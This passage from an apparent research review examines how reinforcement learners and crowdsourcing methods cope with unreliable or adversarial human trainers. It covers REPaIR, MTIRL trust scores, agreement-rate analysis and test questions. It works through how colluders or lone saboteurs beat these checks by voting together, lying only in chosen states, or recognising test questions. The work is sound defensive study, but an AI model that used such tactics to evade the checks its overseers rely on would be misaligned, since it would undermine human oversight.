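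The task's reward is often less trustworthy than REPaIR requires. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe that designers often train learners on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The reward may also depend on the person whose feedback it is supposed to check. In the robot experiments in *GAINS*, Zhang and colleagues subtract a point for the step just before a human takes over, and they note that the success signal can come directly from a human operator. If that operator is also the suspected trainer, the robot can't use the reward to check their feedback independently.

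### A second view of the same state

According to Everitt and colleagues, learning becomes possible again when the evidence about a state doesn't all come through the same possibly faulty channel. An ordinary learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the robot will always observe a high reward there. But it could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

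Everitt and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for learning the true reward of every state in finite expected time. One is that the learner can observe each state's reward from a place known to be uncorrupted. The other is that it can do so from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt. For example, if at most one place is corrupt, three are enough, because at least two of the readings must be true. REPaIR relies on something like the first condition, with the task's reward as the source known to be uncorrupted, although a return is evidence about a whole episode rather than one action.

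The second condition does not help much against a lying trainer. It assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is when it observes. A trainer who lies about moves near the ghost will tell the same lie wherever the learner asks. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgment probably needs different assumptions. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) has the same limit. Its learner asks for approval of an action chosen separately from the one it is taking. This weakens the learner's incentive to tamper with its feedback, but a hostile trainer can lie about either action.

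Repeated observations have a similar weakness. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) notes that when rewards are deterministic, the median recovers them once most samples for each state and action are uncorrupted. Someone can prevent that majority by corrupting every sample of one action, while leaving nearly all other data untouched.

A learner can misuse even good independent evidence. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) turned Everitt and colleagues' result into a game with two buttons, one of which pays. When the reported payouts suddenly swap, either the buttons have changed or the scorekeeper has started lying. Nik Khah gave older language models one verified result, which was enough to tell which had happened, and asked for a one-letter answer without written reasoning. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters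 caught the liar every time. But when nothing had changed and the record matched the report, it still called the honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time.

One record is enough there because a scorekeeper who starts lying must lie on every later round. If a scorekeeper lied on only 5% of rounds, checking one random round would miss the lies 95% of the time.

### A trainer who chooses where to lie

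Kessler Faulkner and colleagues mention that a human teacher might act adversarially, but they corrupted states at random. The calculations below apply their formula and settings to a trainer who chooses which states to corrupt.

The sixteen objects allow 153 states, each a different combination of bin contents. A learner that never overfills a bin needs only 15 of them. If feedback is correct in 80% of states, random corruption affects about three of those 15. An adversarial trainer could lie in all 15 and still be correct in 90% of states.

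Some of these lies would fail immediately. By the time the trainer criticizes the learner for finishing when the bins are right, the learner has already earned its 100 points. If it took the shortest route, that return also gives every earlier action in the episode the highest possible B, and REPaIR reverses the trainer's criticism of all of them together, so the saboteur must stop the learner from reaching the goal even once.

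False criticism can pass REPaIR's check more easily when a good route is long. Suppose a task has a short route worth 94 points and a longer one worth 80, and the worst return is again −110. The learner tries the first step of the short route, the trainer criticizes it, and the episode ends with a return of −60. If the learner already knows the longer route, the trust in this false criticism is 0.74, high enough for REPaIR to keep it under the policy-shaping settings. As with false criticism in Pac-Man, the learner may then avoid the step and never see the return that would show the criticism was false.

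More exploration would fix this, as long as the trainer does not control it. A single success on the short route lowers the trust in the criticism to 0, and later failures cannot raise it again. But that success may take a long time to happen. If TAMER-P follows the feedback 80% of the time and the trainer steers it away from five necessary steps in a row, the learner makes all five choices itself only once in 3,125 attempts on average.

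More exploration would also help with the false praise for finishing at once. That praise has a trust of 0.49 only because some other actions have appeared in nothing but terrible episodes. As the learner tried those actions in better episodes, the lowest B would rise, eventually reaching −26, the best return for filling the bins with all sixteen objects and then finishing. Trust in the praise would then fall to 0.13, and REPaIR would ignore it. The learner hardly needs the filter here, because it loses points as soon as it finishes wrongly.

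Exploration makes things worse when a harmful action sometimes turns out well. Suppose a shortcut gives the best return on record one time in ten and ruins the episode the other nine times. After 22 tries, the learner has a 90% chance of having had at least one lucky episode. From then on, REPaIR fully trusts a saboteur's praise for the shortcut and reverses an honest trainer's warning. Later failures can't change this because the best return never falls. The average return would show the danger, but using it would bring back the problem of blaming good actions for later mistakes.

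Even without chance, the rule can lead REPaIR to reject valid criticism of wasted moves. A learner that puts a fifth object in the first bin and takes it out again can still finish with 92 points. An honest trainer's criticism of the extra placement then has a trust of 0.01, and REPaIR reverses it under the settings for policy shaping and TAMER-P. This may partly explain why REPaIR sometimes did worse than TAMER-P alone when the feedback was perfect, though Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point instead to the benefit of trusting perfect feedback fully.

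The experiment that comes closest to testing a targeted trainer is in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022), which adapted the best-return rule to action advice and added a check on whether the advice for each state was consistent. The simulated adviser was right everywhere on a small grid except in one square. Learning was faster than with no advice when the bad advice in that square varied, but significantly slower when the adviser always recommended the same wrong move there.

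The method did help with partly wrong advice from 28 people. They advised a robot that had to sort objects by weight, but the colours of the objects and boxes misled many of them into sorting by colour. The robot's record of the state included weight but not colour, so much of this bad advice probably appeared inconsistent in that record. A saboteur could avoid this by repeating the same false advice. Consistent false corrections could also mislead newer methods such as *BEE* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of human corrections separately for each dimension of a robot's movement and would treat corrections that never vary as precise.

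Scherf and colleagues also suggest watching for hesitation. In simulation, adding a signal of the adviser's uncertainty made the method faster than learning alone, even when the wrong advice was the same every time. The advantage disappeared when the adviser seemed confident in half of the wrong advice. In the part of the human experiment where people never learned whether the robot had sorted correctly, they gave sorting advice, which was often wrong, faster than other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds versus 1.81).

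## Trust scores based on agreement between trainers

REPaIR and the method of Yamagata and colleagues both check trainers against the task's reward, which helps little when rewards are rare. A learner with several trainers can instead compare their judgments with one another. Multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning (*MTIRL*; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) does this by replacing the task's reward with the trainers' combined verdict on each action, then giving more trust to the trainers who agreed with it. A lone trainer who always lies therefore soon loses trust, but several trainers who tell the same lies can gain it.

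### How MTIRL scores a trainer

After each action, trainers say whether it was the best one available. For each trainer, MTIRL keeps two running totals, α for evidence in the trainer's favour and β for evidence against. These totals give three numbers that always add up to 1:

belief = α / (α + β + 2)

disbelief = β / (α + β + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (α + β + 2)

The trust score is then

trust = belief + a · uncertainty

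where a is the base rate, the trust that a trainer has before any evidence arrives. With a base rate of 0.5, a new trainer has an uncertainty of 1 and a trust score of 0.5. A trainer with α = 8 and β = 2 has a belief of 0.67, an uncertainty of 0.17 and a trust score of 0.75. Guo and colleagues took these formulas from subjective logic, a way of handling probabilities that records how much evidence lies behind each one.

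The trust score plays the same role as C, and MTIRL uses it in both weighted voting and a Bayesian calculation. Suppose a trainer with a trust score of 0.9 calls a move good, and two trainers with scores of 0.6 call it bad. Weighted voting adds up the scores on each side, so "good" gets 0.9 out of 2.1, or 43%, and loses. The Bayesian calculation multiplies odds, as policy shaping does. The first trainer contributes odds of 9 to 1 that the move is good, and the other two each contribute odds of 1.5 to 1 that it is bad. The combined odds are 4 to 1 that the move is good, which is a probability of 80%.

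The Bayesian result is better if the trust scores are accurate, but they aren't at the start. MTIRL therefore gives voting a weight equal to the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered, and gives the Bayesian result the remaining weight. If the uncertainty averages 0.2, the move in the example gets 73% and wins.

The learner then receives a positive reward for the move, and MTIRL updates its evidence about the trainers. The size of the update is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, here about 0.45. The trainer who called the move good gains 0.45 in α, and the two who called it bad each gain 0.45 in β. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a trainer who agrees with the verdict gains trust even when the verdict is wrong.

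MTIRL also stores the trainers' answers for every state-action pair. When the learner returns to a pair, MTIRL recalculates the verdict using the latest trust scores and queries the trainers again with a probability of 1 minus the gap. Most repeat queries are therefore about pairs on which the trainers were split.

### Tests with simulated trainers

Guo and colleagues first tested the scoring without a learner, on 1,000 yes/no questions and 50 simulated trainers. Each trainer had a 10% chance of answering each question, so a question got about five answers. The trainers' average reliability ranged from 0.51 to 1, and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.5. The researchers ran each setting 100 times and compared the blend with the Bayesian calculation alone, weighted voting alone and a simple majority vote.

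The paper reports the accuracies only as curves. The blend was the most accurate method in almost every setting. The exception was a crowd of equally reliable trainers below 0.75, where voting did slightly better, presumably because there were no real differences between trainers for the trust scores to detect. Of 900 statistical comparisons between the blend and the other methods, 487 showed a significant difference. This supports the blend, but in nearly half of the comparisons the test could not distinguish it from a simpler method.

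In the second test, a learner had to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. Its only reward came from five simulated trainers who judged its moves. When the trainers' average reliability was 0.7, the learner came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% with a single trainer. Repeating the doubtful questions helped when average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, although only 38 of 100 comparisons with versions that lacked this feature were significant. Asking all the trainers after every move took about ten times as much feedback and gave worse results over the same range. Guo and colleagues explain that asking for new answers indiscriminately can overturn a correct verdict.

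All of these trainers followed the one-coin model, even those who, at the wider spreads, must have been wrong more often than right.

### Trainers who vouch for one another

Guo and colleagues say they chose subjective logic partly because it can identify malicious users and defend against attacks, but they did not test this. They assume that more than half of the trainers do better than the base rate, which for yes/no questions means better than chance.

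The claim is plausible when there is one habitual liar among honest trainers, because the liar disagrees with nearly every verdict, but it fails against a coalition. The table applies the formulas to five trainers who answer every question. Three always give the same false answer, and the other two are always right.

| Questions so far | Trust in each colluder | Trust in each honest trainer | Gap in favour of the next false verdict |
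|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

The colluders win the first verdict by a plain vote of three to two. This raises their trust scores slightly, which makes the next false verdict more confident and raises their scores again. After ten questions, the Bayesian part of the calculation treats an honest answer as evidence for its opposite. The review feature hardly helps, because with a gap of 0.97, MTIRL has about a 3% chance of repeating a question, and it would put the question to the same five trainers.

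This coalition violates the assumption, since only two of the five trainers beat chance. But a coalition can also do harm while satisfying it. Suppose the three colluders tell the truth on 95% of questions and lie together on the rest. All five trainers now beat chance comfortably. The verdict on the chosen questions is still false by three votes to two, and each of these lies still raises the colluders' trust and lowers that of the honest trainers. The assumption limits how often most trainers are wrong, but it doesn't stop them from being wrong together. (A trainer working alone can also build up trust and then spend it.)

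Colluders can outvote honest trainers on some questions even when they are a minority overall. In the set-up with 50 trainers, suppose that 20 always give the same false answer and 30 are always right. Because only about five trainers answer each question, the colluders outnumber the honest trainers on about 24% of questions by chance, and early on they gain trust each time this happens. The honest trainers outnumber the colluders on about 59% of questions and should eventually gain more trust, but by then the learner has already received the false rewards.

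Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested how much a similar method depends on the majority. Their experts give comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. The learner builds a reward model, a program that predicts how good a stretch of behaviour is, and gives each expert a trust value between −1 and 1. The probability that an expert prefers the first stretch is

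σ(trust × (predicted reward of the first − predicted reward of the second))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. An expert with negative trust tends to prefer the worse behaviour, so the learner reverses that expert's choices.

As with the one-coin model, the answers fit equally well if the reward model and every trust value are reversed. The reversed version would train the learner to do the opposite of what was intended. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two versions by starting the reward model at zero and trusting everyone equally. The first update is then in effect a vote, and the side with more experts determines which version is learned.

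With three reliable experts and one adversarial one, the method found the correct reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200 and gave the reliable expert the negative trust value. The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, adversarial and purely random experts in groups of ten. The method was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Random experts made little difference because they don't consistently push in one direction, so reliable experts need to outnumber only the adversarial ones, rather than form a majority of the whole group.

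The reward model's starting values also matter. When they were large and random instead of zero, the method was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but in 62.5% of runs with one reliable expert and three adversaries, because the starting values set the direction instead of the majority.

Each of these experts labelled a separate set of behaviour pairs, so their judgements could be compared only through the reward model they shared. Giving trainers separate sets doesn't remove the need for an honest majority.

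When the reliable experts did outnumber the adversary, the gain was large. In a simulated robot task with one adversary among four experts, the learner succeeded about 85% of the time, against about 100% for a learner given the true reward. A method that weighted all four experts equally stayed near zero. But that adversary consistently favoured the worse behaviour. In a separate test, Hosseini and colleagues simulated an adversary who acted against the true reward at random, with a probability of 25% or 50%, and reliably otherwise. The learner gave this expert a trust value near zero or slightly above. An expert who lied about only 5% of comparisons would presumably get a clearly positive value.

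### What agreement rates reveal

MTIRL and the method of Hosseini and colleagues both go wrong when too many trainers err together. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi work out how much the answers alone can reveal about such errors. The workers in their study answer yes/no questions, and almost half may err in any pattern, including perfect collusion.

Two workers agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e1 and e2, then

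agreement = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e1·e2 + 2·covariance

The covariance measures how much more often two workers err on the same question than they would by chance. Two workers who are each 90% accurate and err independently agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they err on the same 10% of questions, the covariance is 0.1 − 0.01, or 0.09, and they always agree. If they never err on the same question, they agree 80% of the time.

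Perfect agreement between two workers is a poor sign of accuracy, because it could mean that both were always right, that both were always wrong, or that both deliberately gave the same false answers.

A third worker helps if all three err independently, because the three pairwise agreement rates can then be used to solve for the three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the workers' error rates are either all 10% or all 90%, and assuming that they do better than chance rules out 90%. This method requires knowing beforehand that the workers err independently.

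Suppose the honest workers in a crowd err independently on 10% of questions, while the colluders all give the same false answers on one chosen tenth of the questions and are right elsewhere. The same answers could also be explained by assuming that the colluders are always right and the honest workers are wrong 90% of the time on that tenth and 10% of the time on the rest. Under both explanations, the colluders always agree with one another, and every other pair of workers agrees 82% of the time. Every worker also beats chance under both, since the honest workers' overall error rate is only 18% in the false explanation. Only the sizes of the two groups are left as a basis for choosing between the explanations.

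Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that workers' error rates can be determined if slightly more than half of the workers are honest, even if nobody knows which ones. At least n/2 + 2 of the n workers must follow the one-coin model with an error rate below one half. Any two groups of that size share at least four members, and three independent shared members are enough to determine everyone else's error rate, so two different sets of error rates cannot both meet the condition.

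They also construct a case in which exactly half of the workers follow the one-coin model and the method fails, because the same agreement rates fit two sets of error rates, all below one half. Under one set, only the first half of the workers are accurate and independent, and under the other, only the second half are.

For 50 workers, the condition requires 27 who are honest in this sense, but small groups need a larger share. In a group of five trainers, as in the grid experiment of Guo and colleagues, all five would have to follow the one-coin model. The guarantee allows for an adversary only in groups of six or more.

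The guarantee also assumes accurate agreement rates, which take many shared questions to measure. The bound on the error in the final estimates grows with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. The error in the agreement rates shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many questions. But this is the worst case, and Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on simulated and real data with adversaries.

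A trainer who lies alone poses a different problem. The errors of a "one-coin" worker, who has the same error rate on every question, have zero covariance with anyone else's errors, whatever pattern those follow. Suppose the trainer who lies only near the ghost, and is 95% accurate overall, works alongside honest one-coin trainers who are 90% accurate. The liar agrees with each of them 86% of the time, and so would a trainer who was wrong at random on 5% of moves. Overall agreement rates cannot distinguish the two, even with unlimited data. Someone would have to look at where the disagreements occur, which again means choosing groups of states.

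### Penalties for conflict

Jagabathula and colleagues look for workers whose answers stand out, rather than estimating error rates, and assume that most workers are honest. Their simpler method, the soft penalty, uses only questions that received both a yes and a no. Each side of such a question carries a penalty of 1, which the workers on that side share equally. If four workers say yes and one says no, the four get 0.25 each and the one gets 1. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed questions they answered, and the workers with the highest scores are the suspects.

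This method needs more than an honest majority. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that adversaries who answer yes to everything get higher expected penalties than honest workers only if the share of honest workers, multiplied by their average reliability, exceeds one half. A crowd that is 80% honest with an average reliability of 0.6 falls short, at 0.48.

Colluders can defeat the soft penalty even when they are a tiny part of the crowd. Suppose 1,000 honest workers, who are never wrong, each answer five of 1,000 questions, and every question gets five honest answers. Six colluders answer all 1,000 questions falsely. Each honest worker then has a score of 1/5 and each colluder a score of 1/6. Removing the six highest scorers would remove six honest workers, and a majority vote would get every question wrong.

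The alternative, called the hard penalty, gives each side's whole penalty to one worker, chosen to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. In this example, the six colluders share 1,000 penalties for false answers, about 167 each. The 1,000 honest workers share 1,000 penalties for true answers, one each, so the colluders stand out clearly.

This works because the colluders answered far more questions than anyone else. In interactive reinforcement learning, however, a few trainers may all comment on every move. With three colluders and two honest trainers, 100 disputed moves would give each colluder about 33 penalties and each honest trainer 50, so the hard penalty would flag the honest trainers instead of the colluders.

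Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that some adversaries are impossible to identify from answers alone. They assume that honest workers are always right and that adversaries can see their answers. In the simplest case, one adversary reverses every answer given by one honest worker. Without other information about the workers or the questions, an observer can only guess which of the two to believe. The theorem extends this to k adversaries who reverse the answers of k honest workers. For some ways of distributing the questions, the two groups are indistinguishable, and a guess about which group is honest gets all 2k workers wrong half the time.

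The harm this does depends on which trainers answer which questions. The adversaries can force errors on at least half of any set of questions whose honest answers all come from the same k trainers. When questions go to trainers at random, there are few such sets. With five honest answers per question, the theorem guarantees only that 20 adversaries can force two wrong results. If the same trainers answer every question, adversaries can do far more damage, and if there are as many adversaries as honest trainers, they can reduce every verdict to a guess.

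Jagabathula and colleagues tested the penalties on five real datasets, including judgments about tweets and search results. They used the hard penalty to remove up to ten workers, then ran six standard methods for combining the remaining answers. Accuracy rose by 9.8% on average.

One method accounts for much of that figure. It gained 30.2% because it did very badly on real crowds without the filter, having been designed for crowds in which everyone answers the same number of questions. On one dataset, the filter raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 91.6%. Majority voting gained 3.7%, and the average across the five other methods was about 5.8%. Jagabathula and colleagues also report the best result from removing between one and ten workers, and someone without the right answers could not choose that number so well. They say performance was robust to this number, and that filtering with the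 hard penalty matched or improved the original accuracy in 70% of cases on average.

Many of the removed workers had given the same answer to nearly every question, or answers unrelated to the truth, so they do not look much like saboteurs. The gains across the datasets are good evidence that the filter finds unhelpful workers, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work against people trying to avoid it.

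### More adversaries under stronger assumptions

Traganitis and Giannakis's method can in principle tolerate crowds made up mostly of adversaries. It starts with a table of how often each pair of workers agrees. If the honest workers err independently, their columns in this table follow a common mathematical pattern, which the method uses to sort all the workers into two groups. For questions with K possible answers, it needs more than K² honest workers, however large the crowd, so yes/no questions need at least five. In a crowd of 60 choosing among three answers, ten honest workers would be enough, and the other 50 could be adversaries.

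Sorting the workers into groups does not show which group is honest. Someone must either name a worker they trust or assume that the larger group is honest. The second option again requires adversaries to make up less than half of the workers. Traganitis and Giannakis also assume that adversaries cannot see the honest workers' answers, so adversaries cannot reverse those answers one by one as in the indistinguishability theorem.

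In simulations with 60 workers, the adversaries agreed on false answers to a chosen share of the questions. One kind answered all the remaining questions correctly, and the method detected these adversaries almost perfectly. Another kind made random mistakes on the remaining questions, as an honest worker would. When 30% of the crowd behaved like this and corrupted only a small share of the questions, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. Detection improved as they corrupted more questions.

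The agreement equation shows why such adversaries are hard to detect. Suppose two colluders lie together on 5% of yes/no questions and make independent mistakes on 10% of the rest. They agree with each other on 83% of all questions, nearly the same as the 82% for two honest workers with 90% accuracy. They agree with honest workers slightly less often, on 78% of questions, but chance alone typically shifts an agreement rate by about four points in a sample of 100 shared questions.

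### Honest trainers who make the same mistake

Trainers who share a misconception err on the same questions, just as colluders do, and the covariance in the equation is the same whether or not they planned it. Suppose five volunteers from the sorting experiment of Scherf and colleagues trained one robot through MTIRL, and three of them sorted by colour instead of weight. If colour always indicated the wrong box, the table for the three colluders would apply, and after ten judgments the volunteers who had understood the task would have a trust score of 0.11.

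When the people with the misconception are in the minority, the learner may wrongly treat them as saboteurs. The workers whom Jagabathula and colleagues filtered out included six who were accurate on one kind of answer and inaccurate on the other. Four of them had been judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The researchers suggest that such workers may make systematic errors because they have a biased view of a subjective question.

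On a subjective question, the minority may not be mistaken. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when trainers legitimately want different things, reversing a dissenter's choices could override valid preferences. They suggest using an external anchor to fix the direction of the reward, so that it no longer depends on the majority. Naming one trusted worker, as Traganitis and Giannakis propose, would provide that anchor only if the worker doesn't share the misconception. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, instead have a manager check a few items by hand, which can make even a minority of reliable workers useful.

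## Crowdworkers modelled by skill and by intention

A worker who doesn't know the right answer and one who knows it but gives a false one can end up with the same reliability score. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, try to tell them apart by estimating each worker's skill and whether the worker is honest or adversarial. Their method makes good use of false answers from an unsophisticated adversary, especially when a few test questions with known answers help calibrate the estimates. But it infers intention from the answers alone, and these cannot rule out an honest misconception.

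### Honest, simple and crafty workers

Kurve and colleagues put a worker's skill and a task's difficulty on the same scale. The chance that the worker can solve the task is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(skill − difficulty)))

This is one half when skill equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as skill exceeds difficulty. The number a sets how sharply it changes.

A worker who cannot solve a task, whether honest or adversarial, guesses among all the possible answers. An honest worker who can solve it gives the right answer. A simple adversary who can solve it picks at random from the wrong answers. A crafty adversary does this only on the harder tasks they can solve, and answers easy ones correctly to avoid detection.

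Suppose there are five possible answers and three workers, each with a skill of 5. The crafty adversary starts lying at a difficulty of about 2, and both thresholds have a steepness of 2. The table shows how often each worker gives the right answer.

| Task difficulty | Honest worker | Simple adversary | Crafty adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 3.5 (harder, but solvable) | 96% | 1% | 5% |
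| 8 (too hard) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(The last column follows the paper's verbal description, because its printed probabilities for the crafty adversary add up to 1 only when there are two possible answers.)

With more than two answers, a known adversary is less useful than an honest worker of the same skill. At a difficulty of 3.5, an honest worker's answer multiplies the odds of that answer against any other by about 101. A simple adversary's answer divides those odds by about 26, but does not indicate which of the other four answers is right.

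Simple adversaries are also easier to find when each task has more possible answers. On yes/no questions, two adversaries who know the truth always agree, just as two honest workers would. With five possible answers, the honest workers still always agree, but the adversaries agree on only a quarter of tasks because each picks at random from four false answers. The answers alone can then be enough to tell which group is which. This advantage disappears if the adversaries arrange to give the same false answer, and Kurve and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

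Interpreting yes/no ratings still requires an assumption about which group of raters is honest. The model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), which also accounts for item difficulty, requires a constraint that either rules out or allows adversarial raters.

### How test questions enter the estimate

Kurve and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximization, with the right answers as the hidden variables. The maximization step labels each worker honest or adversarial, depending on which makes their answers more probable, and adjusts the skills and difficulties to improve the fit.

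Trusted experts can answer some of the tasks before the work begins. Kurve and colleagues call these probe tasks, and other researchers call them gold questions. The method holds the experts' answers fixed instead of estimating them. It will probably label a worker adversarial if they get probe tasks wrong despite apparently having the skill to solve them, even if most of the crowd gave the same wrong answers. That label changes how the method interprets the worker's other answers.

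To test this, Kurve and colleagues built simulated crowds of 100 classifiers of varying accuracy and gave them 100 tasks, ten of which were test questions. They then replaced 10% of each crowd with simple adversaries. They also paid 62 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose which of five Asian countries each of 50 photographs showed. Five of the photographs were test questions. The table gives the average number of wrong results for the least accurate simulated crowd on two datasets, and for the photographs when the researchers used the most answers.

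| Crowd | Plain vote | Model without test questions | Model with test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no adversaries | 23.8 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% adversaries | 45.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Skin diseases, no adversaries | 48.0 | 24.2 | 8.6 |
| Skin diseases, 10% adversaries | 62.4 | 32.4 | 7.4 |
| Photographs (out of 50) | 13.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Test questions made little difference for the digits but a large one for the skin diseases, where the crowd was so weak that its answers gave the model little information. Kurve and colleagues also tried a weighted vote that gives negative weights to suspected adversaries. In the skin-disease crowd with adversaries, however, this vote got about 51 results wrong with or without the test questions.

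On the digits, the model made fewer errors after adversaries replaced honest workers. This is surprising, because a known adversary should be less informative than an honest worker. A likely explanation is that the researchers generated the adversaries' answers from the model's own formula, while the honest classifiers did not follow it. The model could therefore interpret the adversaries' answers unusually well. Real saboteurs' answers would probably be harder to interpret.

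The photographs are better evidence, at least about skill. Only a few of the workers could place most of the pictures, and the model identified those workers well enough to cut the errors by three quarters. It needed many answers to do so, and when each worker was assigned only ten photographs, it made 13.9 errors without test questions, against 15.4 for a plain vote. Kurve and colleagues do not report any known saboteurs among the 62 people, so this experiment cannot show whether the adversarial label works on humans.

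The experiments included only simple adversaries. A crafty adversary would probably look like a less skilled honest worker, since both do well on easy tasks and badly on harder ones. In the example above, an honest worker with a skill of 2 would be right 24% of the time at a difficulty of 3.5, compared with 5% for the crafty adversary. On 20 test questions of that difficulty, the honest worker would get about five right and the adversary about one, so enough questions of a suitable difficulty could distinguish them.

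Mistaking the crafty adversary for a weak worker would do little harm, because the model would treat the adversary's answers to the harder tasks as close to guesses, with odds of only 1.25 to 1 over any alternative. The trainer who lies only when the ghost is next to Pac-Man is more dangerous, because those positions may be easy to judge. The model ties a worker's errors to difficulty, so it cannot represent someone who fails on a few chosen easy tasks and succeeds on harder ones.

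### When test questions miss the lie

Test questions work only if saboteurs cannot recognize them. Kurve and colleagues assume they cannot, but Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify the test questions by exploiting the limited size of the test set.

If the concern is laziness, it may be harmless for workers to recognize tests imperfectly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who check an AI system's output, some of which contains planted errors. As long as they cannot identify the planted errors with certainty before doing the work, they have a reason to make an effort on everything. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into finding the error, so workers have already done the work by the time they recognize a test.

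A saboteur can make more use of a partial guess about which questions are tests, by lying only on those that do not look like tests. Suppose 5% of questions are tests and the saboteur tells 40 lies. If the saboteur cannot recognize any tests, there is a 13% chance that none of the lies falls on one. If the saboteur recognizes nine in ten tests and answers those truthfully, the chance rises to 81%.

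The tests must also cover the situations in which the saboteur lies. If those situations make up 2% of tasks, 20 randomly chosen test questions will miss them with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. It takes 149 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. One wrong answer would be weak evidence of sabotage, because an honest worker who is 95% accurate has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 questions.

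A designer who knows in which states a lie would do the most damage can test trainers on those states. In Pac-Man, they could show the trainer recorded positions where the ghost is in the next square and the designer already knows the right move. Twenty such questions would expose a trainer who lies about all of them. But to choose the questions, the designer must guess which states a saboteur will target, just as they must when grouping states for separate reliability estimates.

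### A reliable minority and a few ratings by the manager

Steinhardt and colleagues study a setting in which workers rate a large collection of items and a manager wants to select the best ones. Only a fraction α of the workers need to be reliable, and α can be less than half. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. After all the ratings are in, the manager personally rates a small random sample, so the method does not need test questions prepared in advance.

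The method assumes that reliable workers roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager's ratings show which group to believe. Finding the groups is the hard part, because two workers will usually have rated almost none of the same items. So the method fills in a table of likely ratings for every worker by assuming that many of its rows follow the same pattern.

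The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable workers are in the minority. Without them, adversaries could form a second group that behaves exactly like the reliable one but with the items shuffled, and the manager could not tell from the workers' ratings which group was reliable.

Let β be the fraction of items the manager wants to select, and let ε be the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many items as workers, the amounts of work that suffice grow in proportion to

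ratings per worker: 1 / (β·α³·ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1/(α·β·ε)) / (β·ε²)

The number of ratings needed from each worker and from the manager doesn't depend on the number of workers, so a manager could oversee a million people with the same effort as a thousand. Halving the share of reliable workers multiplies the ratings per worker by eight but barely changes the manager's. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies the ratings per worker by 16 and the manager's by a little over four.

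The figures for workers can be very large. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the first expression comes to 12.5 million, although this is not a literal count because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary, but show that the manager's share is close to the minimum. The result is best read as proof that a minority can be enough, rather than as a practical estimate of the work required.

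The method also assumes that "reliable" workers err independently of one another and that, when the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, their ratings on average agree with the manager's. The manager's ratings may be noisy but must be right on average. If the manager has a misconception, the method will choose the workers who share it.

The guarantee concerns average quality, so it may not prevent a lie that affects only a few items. With ε = 0.1, up to a tenth of the selected items could be worthless. To protect against a lie that affects 2% of them, the manager would have to reduce ε to 0.02, which multiplies the number of ratings needed from each worker by 625.

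A manager can use fewer checks on such a lie by checking only when enough workers disagree. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes a method that accepts the majority's answer when the majority is large enough and otherwise asks a trusted source. If 30% of workers are honest and each is wrong 10% of the time, at most about 73% of the crowd should give a false answer, so a larger majority must be right. When the majority is smaller, the trusted answer exposes many of the adversaries and the method removes them, so adversaries can avoid the risk of removal only by telling the truth.

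This method has an advantage over random test questions when a trainer lies only near the ghost. The honest trainers would dispute the lie, so the manager would know where to check. However, honest workers who make a mistake on a checked question also face removal, and the method may have to start again with the full crowd.

### Inferring knowledge and intention together

Test questions and a manager's ratings show which answers are false, but they don't show why. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in children, who learn most words from other people and must decide whom to believe. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears someone name an object and tries to infer three things at once: the object's real name, whether the speaker knows it, and whether the speaker wants to help. By Bayes' rule,

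P(name, knowledge, helpfulness | what the speaker says) ∝ P(what the speaker says | name, knowledge, helpfulness) × P(name) × P(knowledge) × P(helpfulness)

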